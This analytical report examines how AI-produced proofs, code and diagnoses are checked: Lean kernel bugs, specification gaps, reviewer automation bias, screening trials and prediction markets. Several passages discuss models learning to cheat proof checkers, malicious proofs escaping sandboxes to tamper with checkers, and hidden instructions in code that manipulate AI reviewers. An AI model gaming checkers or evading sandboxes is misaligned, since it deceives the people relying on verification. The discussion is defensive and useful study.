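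Several other bugs came to light that summer. On 22 July the developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the notes for an earlier release from Lean (2026). Exploiting it required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. A tool called Comparator prevents this. It runs an untrusted proof in a sandbox, exports the result to a file that contains no executable code, and checks that the theorem is the one the user asked for. The Collatz bug could get past Comparator too. Lean's notes for a later release mention other bugs that could do so unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

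The fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published in September relied on a weaker part of the trusted base. Lean can accept the result of running compiled code as evidence in a proof, which means trusting the compiler as well as the kernel. For one function that extracts part of a text, the compiled code and the logical definition gave different results, which produced a contradiction. Lean's list of the proof's assumptions included an extra one for the compiler, so a careful user could have spotted the problem, but this kind of list did not reveal the kernel bug.

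These bugs were the background to the $256 bet between Max and Thomas. Max bet that, within a year, an AI-written proof of an apparently significant result would pass Comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention before anybody found a flaw, either in Lean or in the statement of the theorem. Max expects AI companies to train models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, and some of those models to learn to cheat.

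Thomas, who writes programs that inspect and extend Lean, agrees that more bugs will appear but thinks experts will notice them quickly. To escape notice, a false proof has to behave normally under every kind of inspection, and most tricks break easily. For example, when someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Reviewers of that disproof, including Claude, could tell that it relied on a trick. Thomas is more worried about a small trick hidden in a very large proof, since models can now produce 100 million lines of code.

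### Proofs for 123 libraries

Proofs of that size already exist. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the company Theorem. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the length in its title, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion lines. People could not read either amount, but they don't need to as long as the checker is sound and they have read the theorems.

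The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes widely used open-source software. Each library has small test programs, called entry points, that feed it data. A fuzzer runs an entry point on as many inputs as time allows. Claude instead proved what the entry point would do on every input under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

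Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and patched some of them before completing the proofs. These libraries were already in a fuzzing project, so this is direct evidence that proof can reveal faults that fuzzing misses.

The theorems require only that the program exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code), and not that its output be correct. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every archive could satisfy them, just as a program that returns an empty list can meet a poor specification for sorting. Crashes and memory errors still matter a great deal, because attackers often exploit them. They are also easy to rule out in a specification, since nearly everyone agrees that a library should not have them, and the same requirement suits both a font reader and an audio decoder.

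The proofs also cover only the code that can be reached from the 239 entry points, about two per library. An application that calls other functions, or calls the same ones in a different order, may run code that no proof covers. The model assumes a single-threaded program running on Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most personal computers and servers use x86 processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code, so the theorems do not apply directly to the copy of a library on a typical laptop.

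A week later, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 announced a proof for x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program, from start to finish, including the standard C library. Leip believes it is the first published proof of this kind. Both projects proved theorems about compiled code, which removes the compiler from the trusted base because any mistake it made is in the code that the proof covers. The description of the processor and operating system remains in the trusted base, and x86 is harder to describe correctly than RISC-V.

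As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work shifts to deciding what to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write a formal description of a piece of the company's software. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed bug fixes, including some for bugs that depended on the timing of simultaneous operations. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but argue that such a run does not establish that the code is correct, because the model chose both the abstractions and the properties to prove. Their company sells formal verification, so it benefits if customers believe that specifications need experts, but the Dafny experiment and the libcrux errors suggest that they are right.

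Keles similarly complains that people use "formally verified" for very different things. The phrase could refer to a proof that a library never crashes, a proof that decompression reverses compression, or a Dafny program with no postcondition. Readers can tell which faults a proof rules out only by checking the theorem and its assumptions.

### Short statements in mathematics

The specification gap is much smaller when a theorem's statement is short and familiar. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude wrote the proof largely on its own in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of Lean. But the theorem's statement fits in one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2.

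Anyone who understands powers and whole numbers can compare the Lean version of that line with the original. The intermediate theorems don't need the same scrutiny, because the kernel checks that they lead to the final statement. An oddly stated one would either still support the conclusion or cause the proof to fail. The theorem is also about numbers themselves, so there is no processor, user or file format to describe incorrectly.

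The trusted base matters as much here as it does for software. The fake proof from Trail of Bits had the same one-line conclusion as Claude's proof, so a reader could not have told them apart from the statement alone. Checking the list of assumptions could have revealed the difference, and so could running an independent checker that does not rely on compiled code.

Other theorems are harder to read. A result about an advanced mathematical object may be short only because its terms rest on hundreds of earlier definitions, and a mistake in any of them changes what the theorem means. Max and Thomas recommend treating new definitions with the same suspicion as new axioms, and want better tools for limiting how many definitions a reader has to trust.

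### Proofs about AI systems

Some researchers want to use proofs to guarantee that AI systems themselves are safe. The best-known proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the chance of a certain harm.

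In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs are about symbols, while the harms people fear from AI happen in the physical world. No one has a complete set of rules for how a human body responds to a new molecule, or measurements precise enough to apply such rules. A proof that an AI system will never help cause a pandemic would therefore depend on a model of biology and human behaviour that nobody knows how to write.

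Supporters can reply that engineers already rely on imperfect models. A bridge designer can use a cautious estimate of the steel's strength without describing every atom. The proposal also explicitly makes its guarantee relative to the world model. This reply is good where cautious estimates exist, as they do for steel, but it is much weaker for a system that can talk to people, write software and act in ways its designers did not foresee, because there is no agreed safety margin for effects such as a machine's ability to persuade people.

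Recent progress in proving software correct does little to settle this dispute. Claude can now write proofs that would once have taken experts years, but Dickson's objection is about the model and the specification, which faster proof-writing does not provide. Even short programming exercises were hard to specify in the Dafny experiment. Specifying "harm" is harder, and a mistake would be more serious if people dropped other safeguards because of the proof.

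Proof has a more modest use in the software around an AI system. A developer might prove that a sandbox never lets a program open a file outside a given folder, or that a payment system never sends money without an authorised signature. These properties are short, and people can model the software's behaviour fairly completely. Max and Thomas suggest a verified sandbox for Comparator itself, so that a malicious proof could not escape and tamper with the checker.

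Even there, the hardware can behave in ways the model rules out. Max gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads some memory cells so rapidly that the contents of neighbouring cells change. A proof that the program never writes to those neighbouring cells would be correct, but their contents would still change. Monitoring the machine while it runs might reveal such a change, so a proved sandbox is a reason to worry less about its code, but not to stop watching what the AI system does.

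## Human review: judgment, attention and dependence on the machine

A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but somebody still has to judge whether the specification is right. Suppose a hotel orders a booking system and specifies that guests can reserve any free room on any future date. The hotel closes every January, but nobody wrote that down because all the staff know it. A system that takes bookings for January meets its specification and passes its tests, but a receptionist who tries it will see the problem within minutes.

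Wan and colleagues consider human verdicts the closest available measure of what a task was meant to achieve. Someone who watches two recordings of a robot folding a shirt can pick the better one without first defining "better". Such verdicts are expensive and sometimes inconsistent, so developers use them to train cheaper neural checks. If the human raters shared a mistake, a neural check trained on their verdicts may repeat it, even though it looks like a separate layer.

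People and models also notice different faults, as the railway checkers and testers did. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. The overlap in specific criticisms was 20.9% between two AI reviewers, 5.1% between a human and an AI, and 3.4% between two humans. Of the points only the AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct, so each kind of reviewer added something.

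The 3.4% is less favorable to human reviewers than it looks, because if two experts on the same paper hardly ever raise the same point, each has left out most of what the other found. Reviewers may skip points they consider minor, so the figure is not a miss rate, but one expert's review clearly doesn't cover everything that could be raised about a paper.

### Thirty-two models and a handful of people

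Kohli's nine AI judges were worth about two independent votes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared a panel of 32 models directly with people. For three of the same tasks, in which 100 people had labelled each item, they calculated how many randomly chosen people would reflect the opinions of all 100 as well as the panel did.

Suppose 60 people choose the first of three labels, 30 the second and 10 the third. The panel's error is the sum of the squared gaps between its shares and theirs. A single random person has an expected error of

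1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54,

and m people together have an expected error of 0.54/m. If all 32 models choose the first label, their error is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26, so on this item the panel is worth 0.54/0.26 ≈ 2.1 people.

Across 1,000 items per task, the panel was worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on the three tasks. Doubling it to 64 similar models would have added at most about 0.1 of a person. A different panel of 32, which judged whether online comments were toxic, was worth 1.5 people. Li and colleagues also measured how varied the models' departures from human opinion were. By that measure, the panels were worth 4.2 to 6.5 people on the first three tasks and 2.8 on toxicity. These numbers are higher because departures can vary widely and still not cancel out in the average.

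In the worked example, the panel scored poorly because every model gave the most popular answer. The results therefore measure how well models can replace a survey of opinion, which matters for questions such as whether a comment is offensive, but not how many bugs or false proofs 32 models would miss compared with three people.

Choosing the models well helped more than adding more of them. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two with models less like the rest. This raised the measure of variety by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, though they chose the replacements using the same items on which they measured the gain.

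### More work than reviewers can read

In June 2025 a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of its developers and found that the company reached the target in the tenth month. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

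| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Multiplying the shares in the table by the growth in volume suggests that the number of changes that went through without a written comment from a person roughly quadrupled.

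He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, and the share of changes that developers later reversed even fell slightly. But that share doesn't reflect unnoticed defects or code that has become hard to maintain. Written comments also don't fully measure attention, since a reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing to say.

Reviewers of academic papers can no longer rely on polished prose as a sign of careful work. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that polish used to be evidence of care because it took so long to produce. Now one author can generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle.

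*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents should replace human inspection of code. The paper acknowledges that a model may silently approve a change where an unsure person would typically speak up, and that it may overlook the same vulnerabilities it tends to write. Its main remedy is to require several models to agree, which is a weaker check than it sounds because different models share many errors. The paper may also overestimate human reviewers. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests had a human approval with no comment.

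### Attention and expertise

Reviewers have to stay alert even when faults are rare. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists who read hundreds of images a week. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* suggests that seeing mostly normal images may make readers more likely to miss abnormal ones.

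This is plausible, but fatigue is hard to separate from the difficulty of the images. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that Germany's screening programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, despite using two readers. Tired readers may have missed some of the rest, but others were probably not yet visible.

Even an attentive reviewer may lack the expertise to find an error in difficult material. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that their system, OSVerify, found an error in an early version of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, which had gone unproved for over 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed the error.

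A reviewer who cannot judge a whole argument might be able to check small pieces of it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out when such checks are enough. Each check needs a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers, and the reviewer must rarely make mistakes. Adding checks catches more false claims but also makes it more likely that a true claim will be rejected by mistake. Suppose a reviewer carries out each check correctly 99% of the time, and any slip leads to a rejection. A true claim then passes all 50 of 50 checks with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

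Zhang and colleagues tested their approach only with a second model in place of the human reviewer. They also describe an earlier experiment in which each human judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Undue trust in the machine

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. People may miss a fault because the machine did not flag it, or follow its incorrect advice.

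*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group's first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others.

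Only half the cases contained planted errors, so the drop on those cases was probably about twice the average drop of 14 points. But every physician had access to AI recommendations, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which novice readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

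In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases it led an expert to abandon a correct answer. A time limit did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger and increased the influence of the AI's estimate.

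*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers who had little knowledge of the task and no stake in the answer. The effect was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks similar to their usual work. Lack of expertise is a less likely explanation for the result of the trial in Pakistan, because its participants were physicians making diagnoses, though no real patient was at risk.

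Showing people a model's reasoning does not reliably prevent its wrong answers from misleading them. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who had received a misleading answer from the model were still misled after they saw its reasoning.

### Who sees whose answer

Automation bias can make two layers behave more like one. Suppose a model misses 10% of faults, and a reviewer who doesn't see the model's verdict catches 80% of those. Then 2% of all faults get past both. If seeing the model's approval makes the reviewer miss half of the faults the model missed, 5% get past both.

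In an experiment with 29 developers, reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), some developers reviewed a program unaided and others started from an automated review. The second group kept 89% of the issues the automated review listed and looked mostly at the places it mentioned. Starting from the automated review neither increased the number of serious faults they found nor saved time. The unaided developers varied much more in where they looked, so the shared starting point removed some of the diversity that several reviewers can provide.

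An obvious remedy for dependence on the machine is to have the person answer first. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial with 70 US physicians. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% initially and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion and revising. The difference between the two groups' final scores was not statistically significant. The AI alone scored 87% to 90%, depending on how the researchers calculated it, so neither order clearly improved on the AI.

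Having the physician answer first kept the physician's initial judgment independent, but not the AI's. The physician pasted the answer into the system along with the case, and the AI tended to repeat it despite instructions to analyse the case independently first. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of 29 cases, compared with 3% of 29 matched cases where the AI had not seen the physician's answer. To keep two layers separate, designers have to hide each layer's answer from the other until both answers are recorded.

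*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a breast screening study that came close to this arrangement. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The three readers together did better than the usual two, but adding the AI saves no reading time because both radiologists still read every mammogram.

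Telling reviewers which verdicts to doubt takes fewer resources. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark score and a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three models from other families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

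The traffic light may protect people less in ordinary use. Other models can often spot an error planted by a researcher, but they are less likely to detect one they would have made themselves. If they missed it, the light would be green, and the physician would have even more reason to trust the wrong answer.

### Filtering before the expert reads

Scarce reviewers can also read only what survives an automatic filter. OSVerify does this for mathematical solutions.

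1. A model splits the solution into parts, and splits those again.
2. It searches the whole solution and each part for possible errors.
3. A validator judges each suspected error 16 times, deciding whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution.
4. The filter rejects the solution if any suspected error gets enough votes. Experts read the rest.

Valid solutions to hard problems are rare, so throwing one away is a serious loss. Nie and colleagues therefore capped the share of valid solutions that the filter could reject, then measured how many faulty ones got through. The table shows the results with a 5% cap and gpt-oss-120b.

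| Faulty solutions that passed | Putnam100 (competition) | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval (research) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 votes on the whole solution | 61.6% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| OSVerify | 29.6% | 15.3% | 42.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 10.4% | 16.8% | 37.7% |

Nie and colleagues set the cut-offs using the same solutions they report these results on, so the error rates may be higher on new problems. They also chose fairly weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's ability.

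If a share p of solutions is valid, and the filter has miss rate m and false rejection rate f, then for each valid solution that survives, experts must read

1 + (1 − p)m / (p(1 − f)) solutions.

Suppose one solution in 100 is valid. With the research-level results, experts would read about 45 solutions for each valid one, compared with 68 after simple voting and 100 without a filter. This saves a lot of work, but nearly all the solutions they read would still be wrong. The remaining faults would be the ones that were hard for the filter to detect. If they are also hard for experts to detect, experts will miss a larger share of them than of the faults in an unfiltered pile.

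Filters like this can also help after people have finished checking. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI and found mistakes in every one. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the papers' main conclusions still held after the corrections.

### A trial judged by later cancers

Sweden's MASAI trial tested a combination of radiologists and AI by what later happened to patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, an AI first scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.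 The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between rounds or within two years of the last round.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

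The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to test whether the rate with AI support was at most 20% higher, and the upper end of the interval is just inside that limit. The 12% reduction could be due to chance, so the trial does not show that AI support prevents interval cancers. But AI support reduced the reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

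The higher sensitivity is harder to interpret. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. That is 1.4 more per 1,000, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The position paper describes the extra detection as a real benefit because most of these cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But each extra cancer found raises the measured sensitivity, even if it would not have appeared as an interval cancer.

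The trial tested a whole procedure, so its success does not mean that radiologists and AI miss different cancers. Other results suggest that AI also misses many of the cancers that people miss. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the older of two versions gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's system detected 25.0% of interval cancers in British data. Some interval cancers may not have been visible at screening.

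MASAI could measure missed cancers because most dangerous ones are eventually found. Even so, it took more than 100,000 women and two years of follow-up to compare roughly 82 interval cancers with 93. Unlike cancer screening, code review also faces deliberate deception, because someone submitting code can hide instructions in it to manipulate an AI reviewer. *The End of Code Review* acknowledges that no complete defence against this exists.

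In much other work, errors may never be found. A security flaw that two reviewers miss can go unnoticed for years, and if an attacker finds it first, the owner may never learn of it. In He and colleagues' study, the closest equivalent to an interval cancer is a change that developers later reversed, but developers reverse a change only after they notice a problem. A steady reversal rate could therefore mean that the reviewers missed very little, or that nobody has yet found what they missed.

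## Market checks: prediction markets, bounties and paid auditors

In a market check, people gain by being right about whether something is sound, whereas a salaried reviewer usually earns the same whether or not a fault slips through. Participants choose their own methods, so one might read the code while another runs a fuzzer. The reward should attract people who know something that the other layers missed.

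Markets can make it profitable to find errors. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if a claim proves true. If the contract costs 90 cents and a trader knows the claim is false, the trader can profit by betting against it, and the bet lowers the price, which warns everyone else. A bug bounty offers payment to anyone who reports a real fault. An insurer that charges too little to cover a dangerous factory loses money on payouts, and one that charges too much for a safe factory loses the customer to a rival that inspected it more carefully. An auditor is paid to inspect, so finding an error is profitable only if the fee depends on it.

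### What a trader earns by finding a fault

Few people would bet on whether one software library is sound, so a trader who knew of a fault might find nobody to bet against. To solve this, the economist Robin Hanson proposed an automated market maker, which trades with anyone at a price set by a formula. Hanson (2003) explains in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that it still works when hardly anyone trades. With a single trader, it becomes a scoring rule, which pays a forecaster according to how much probability they gave to what happened. The best-known version is the logarithmic market scoring rule. Hanson (2007) describes its properties in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*.

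Take a market with two outcomes, "faulty" and "sound". A share in an outcome pays 1 if that outcome is true and nothing otherwise. If traders hold q₁ shares in "faulty" and q₂ in "sound", the cost function is

C(q) = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)),

where b is a number that the operator chooses. A trader who changes the holdings pays the resulting change in C. The price of "faulty" is the rate at which C rises as traders buy it:

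price of "faulty" = e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)).

The two prices always add up to 1, so people can read them as probabilities. With b = 100 and no shares sold, each price is 0.5. Suppose a trader examines the library and rightly concludes that it is 80% likely to be faulty.

1. To raise the price of "faulty" to 80%, the trader buys 100 × ln(0.8/0.2) = 138.6 shares.
2. C rises from 100 × ln 2 = 69.3 to 100 × ln 5 = 160.9, so the shares cost 91.6.
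3. If the library is faulty, the shares pay 138.6, a profit of 47.0. If it is sound, the trader loses 91.6.
4. The expected profit is 0.8 × 47.0 − 0.2 × 91.6 ≈ 19.

According to *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010), a trader who moves the price of an outcome from p to p′ gains b × ln(p′/p) if that outcome occurs, so traders maximize their expected gain by moving the price to their true belief. For example, if b is 100 and the price is 50%, a trader who believes the probability is 80% expects to gain 19.3 by moving the price to 80%, compared with 16.7 by stopping at 70% and 14.8 by going on to 90%.

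If the examination costs more than 19, nobody will do it for the money, and the fault will go unfound. Even an examination that settled the question would earn only 69.3. That is also the most the operator can lose, since *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) gives the limit as b × ln n for n outcomes. The blog post *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* therefore suggests setting b according to the importance of the question. To justify a 10,000-dollar security review that moved a trader's estimate from 50% to 80%, the operator would need a b of about 52,000 and could lose about 36,000 dollars. As the post points out, the operator pays for this information but everyone can use it, so people may be reluctant to fund such markets.

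Rare faults are a harder case because the market pays little, on average, for looking for them. Suppose the price of "faulty" starts at 1% and is accurate. Someone who proves that the library is faulty gains 461, but only one examination in a hundred will end that way. Including the tiny profit from confirming that a library is sound, a conclusive examination earns 5.6 on average.

A prediction market also pays traders only for new information. *LOPMM* (2026) shows that the operator's cost depends on the starting and final prices, not on the number of trades in between. If one trader's examination moves the price to 80%, a second trader who repeats the examination and reaches the same estimate can't profit. A software team that wanted that second opinion would have to pay for it some other way.

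### Betting on whether findings replicate

Science provides a good test of prediction markets because researchers can repeat a published study with new data and see whether the result holds up. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, ran markets on 44 psychology studies that other teams were about to repeat. The two rounds had 47 and 45 active traders, each given $100 to trade with. A contract paid $1 if the new study found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

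Researchers finished 41 of the replications, and the market price was on the right side of 50% for 29 of them (71%). The same traders' survey answers from before the market opened were right for 23 of 40 (58%). Only 16 of the 41 findings replicated, so predicting failure every time would have been right for 61%, though nobody knew the replication rate in advance. The average price was 55%, well above the 39% of findings that replicated.

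A later project by Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Thirteen replicated, and the markets correctly predicted whether the result would replicate for 18 of the 21, according to *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (Center for Open Science, 2018). *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* found that across four such projects, markets were right 73% of the time and surveys 66%.

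Traders in replication markets tend to be too optimistic. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found an average price of 70% for classic studies, of which 57% replicated. The correlation between price and outcome was 0.43 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.69). They also cite a pooled analysis of earlier markets that found prices were on average 14 percentage points too high. A market with this bias would miss more errors when used as a check.

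The newest large project, SCORE, involved 865 researchers and attempted to replicate findings from 164 papers. About 49% succeeded by the usual criterion, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Within SCORE, one team ran markets and incentivised surveys on 3,000 papers, while another had small groups discuss the papers and then combined their estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares both sets of forecasts with 37 replications. The markets were right 73% of the time and the discussion groups 68%, a difference of about two studies. Both methods ranked a study that replicated above one that did not 76% of the time.

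Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from asking many informed people, and betting adds a little. A team that cannot run a market could get much of the benefit from a well-organised survey.

### Traders who consult the same model

A market's traders can be separate people with separate money and still not provide an independent check, because they may all rely on the same AI model. Suppose a hundred traders ask one model whether a library is sound, and it gives a probability of 90%. The first trader moves the price of "sound" to 90%, and the other ninety-nine see no profit in moving it further. The price is then one model's estimate, including any errors that the model shares with other models.

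One advantage of a market over a panel of AI judges is that a lone dissenter who is right can profit instead of being outvoted. With b = 100, someone who knows that the library is faulty can earn 100 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 161 by moving the price of "faulty" from 10% to 50%, and 230 by moving it nearly to 100%. The more confident the models are in their mistake, the more a trader can earn by correcting it. This works only if someone has the missing knowledge and enough money to outweigh the traders who follow the model.

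In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) let people and trading bots bet in the same markets on whether findings would replicate. The bots were trained on 402 earlier replications, using 41 features such as a paper's statistics and its authors' characteristics, and were not language models. The human traders were researchers in the relevant fields. Fifteen of the 30 findings also had a market with only human traders. In the table, a finding counts as flagged if its final price was below 50%.

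| Traders | Failed findings flagged (of 7) | Sound findings wrongly flagged (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Bots | 0 | 0 |
| Bots and people | 0 | 1 |
| People | 4 | 3 |

The bots alone priced all 30 findings between 61% and 76%, although 13 failed. People alone flagged four of the seven failures in the table, but the mixed market of people and bots flagged none of those four. On the other 15 findings, the mixed market flagged two of six failures.

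Chakravorti and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion, because the mixed market's prices were closer to the outcomes than the bots' prices in four of six fields. Average error is a reasonable measure of a forecast, but it can improve even if the market misses every failure. The sample is also small, and the result may partly reflect the difference in budgets. Each bot had $500 per market and each person had $25, although the researchers tuned the market to balance their influence. Chakravorti and colleagues also cite work by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but could make the crowd less accurate.

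Machine forecasters may be getting better. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* reports that the automated systems in SCORE, which included a market made up of bots, could not distinguish findings that replicated from those that did not. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* reports that in a later contest, none of the ten teams in the first round beat a forecaster who answers 50% every time. All fifteen teams in the second round beat that baseline, after the organisers had released the first round's results for training. Their forecasts for findings that replicated still overlapped heavily with their forecasts for those that did not. More accurate bots would improve a market's prices, but bots trained on the same few hundred replications could still make the same mistakes.

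### Claims that settle late or never

A prediction market can pay traders only once someone establishes the answer, and many claims about software have no natural date for settling them. An operator can close the market after a year and pay out according to whether anyone has found a fault, but traders will then forecast whether a fault will be found within the year. If every tester misses a fault, the market pays out as if the software were sound. A trader who suspects such a fault but cannot demonstrate it therefore has no reason to bet on it, so the market misses the same faults as the procedure used to settle it.

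Long delays also discourage trading. In the earlier example, the first share in "faulty" costs about 0.50 and pays 0.80 on average. If the answer won't be known for ten years, 0.50 in a savings account at 5% interest would grow to 0.81 by then, so the trader does better by leaving the money there.

People can still dispute the answer after an investigation is finished. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), one of the main SCORE papers, applied thirteen definitions of successful replication and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Market operators can avoid disputes by fixing one definition beforehand, but this creates another specification gap, because the price then forecasts success under that definition, which may not be what users of the market care about.

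An operator who can't afford to settle every claim can settle a sample. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024), 162 social scientists traded on 41 studies. They knew that the researchers would repeat only the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two picked at random from the remaining 17. Without the random picks, traders would have had no reason to trade on studies in the middle. The researchers scaled up the payoffs on those studies to offset their 2 in 17 chance of selection, which implies a factor of 8.5.

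Ten of the 12 studies with the highest market forecasts replicated, compared with four of the 12 with the lowest. Both randomly chosen studies failed to replicate. The market was therefore useful for deciding which studies to check first, but two of the 12 studies with the highest forecasts still failed.

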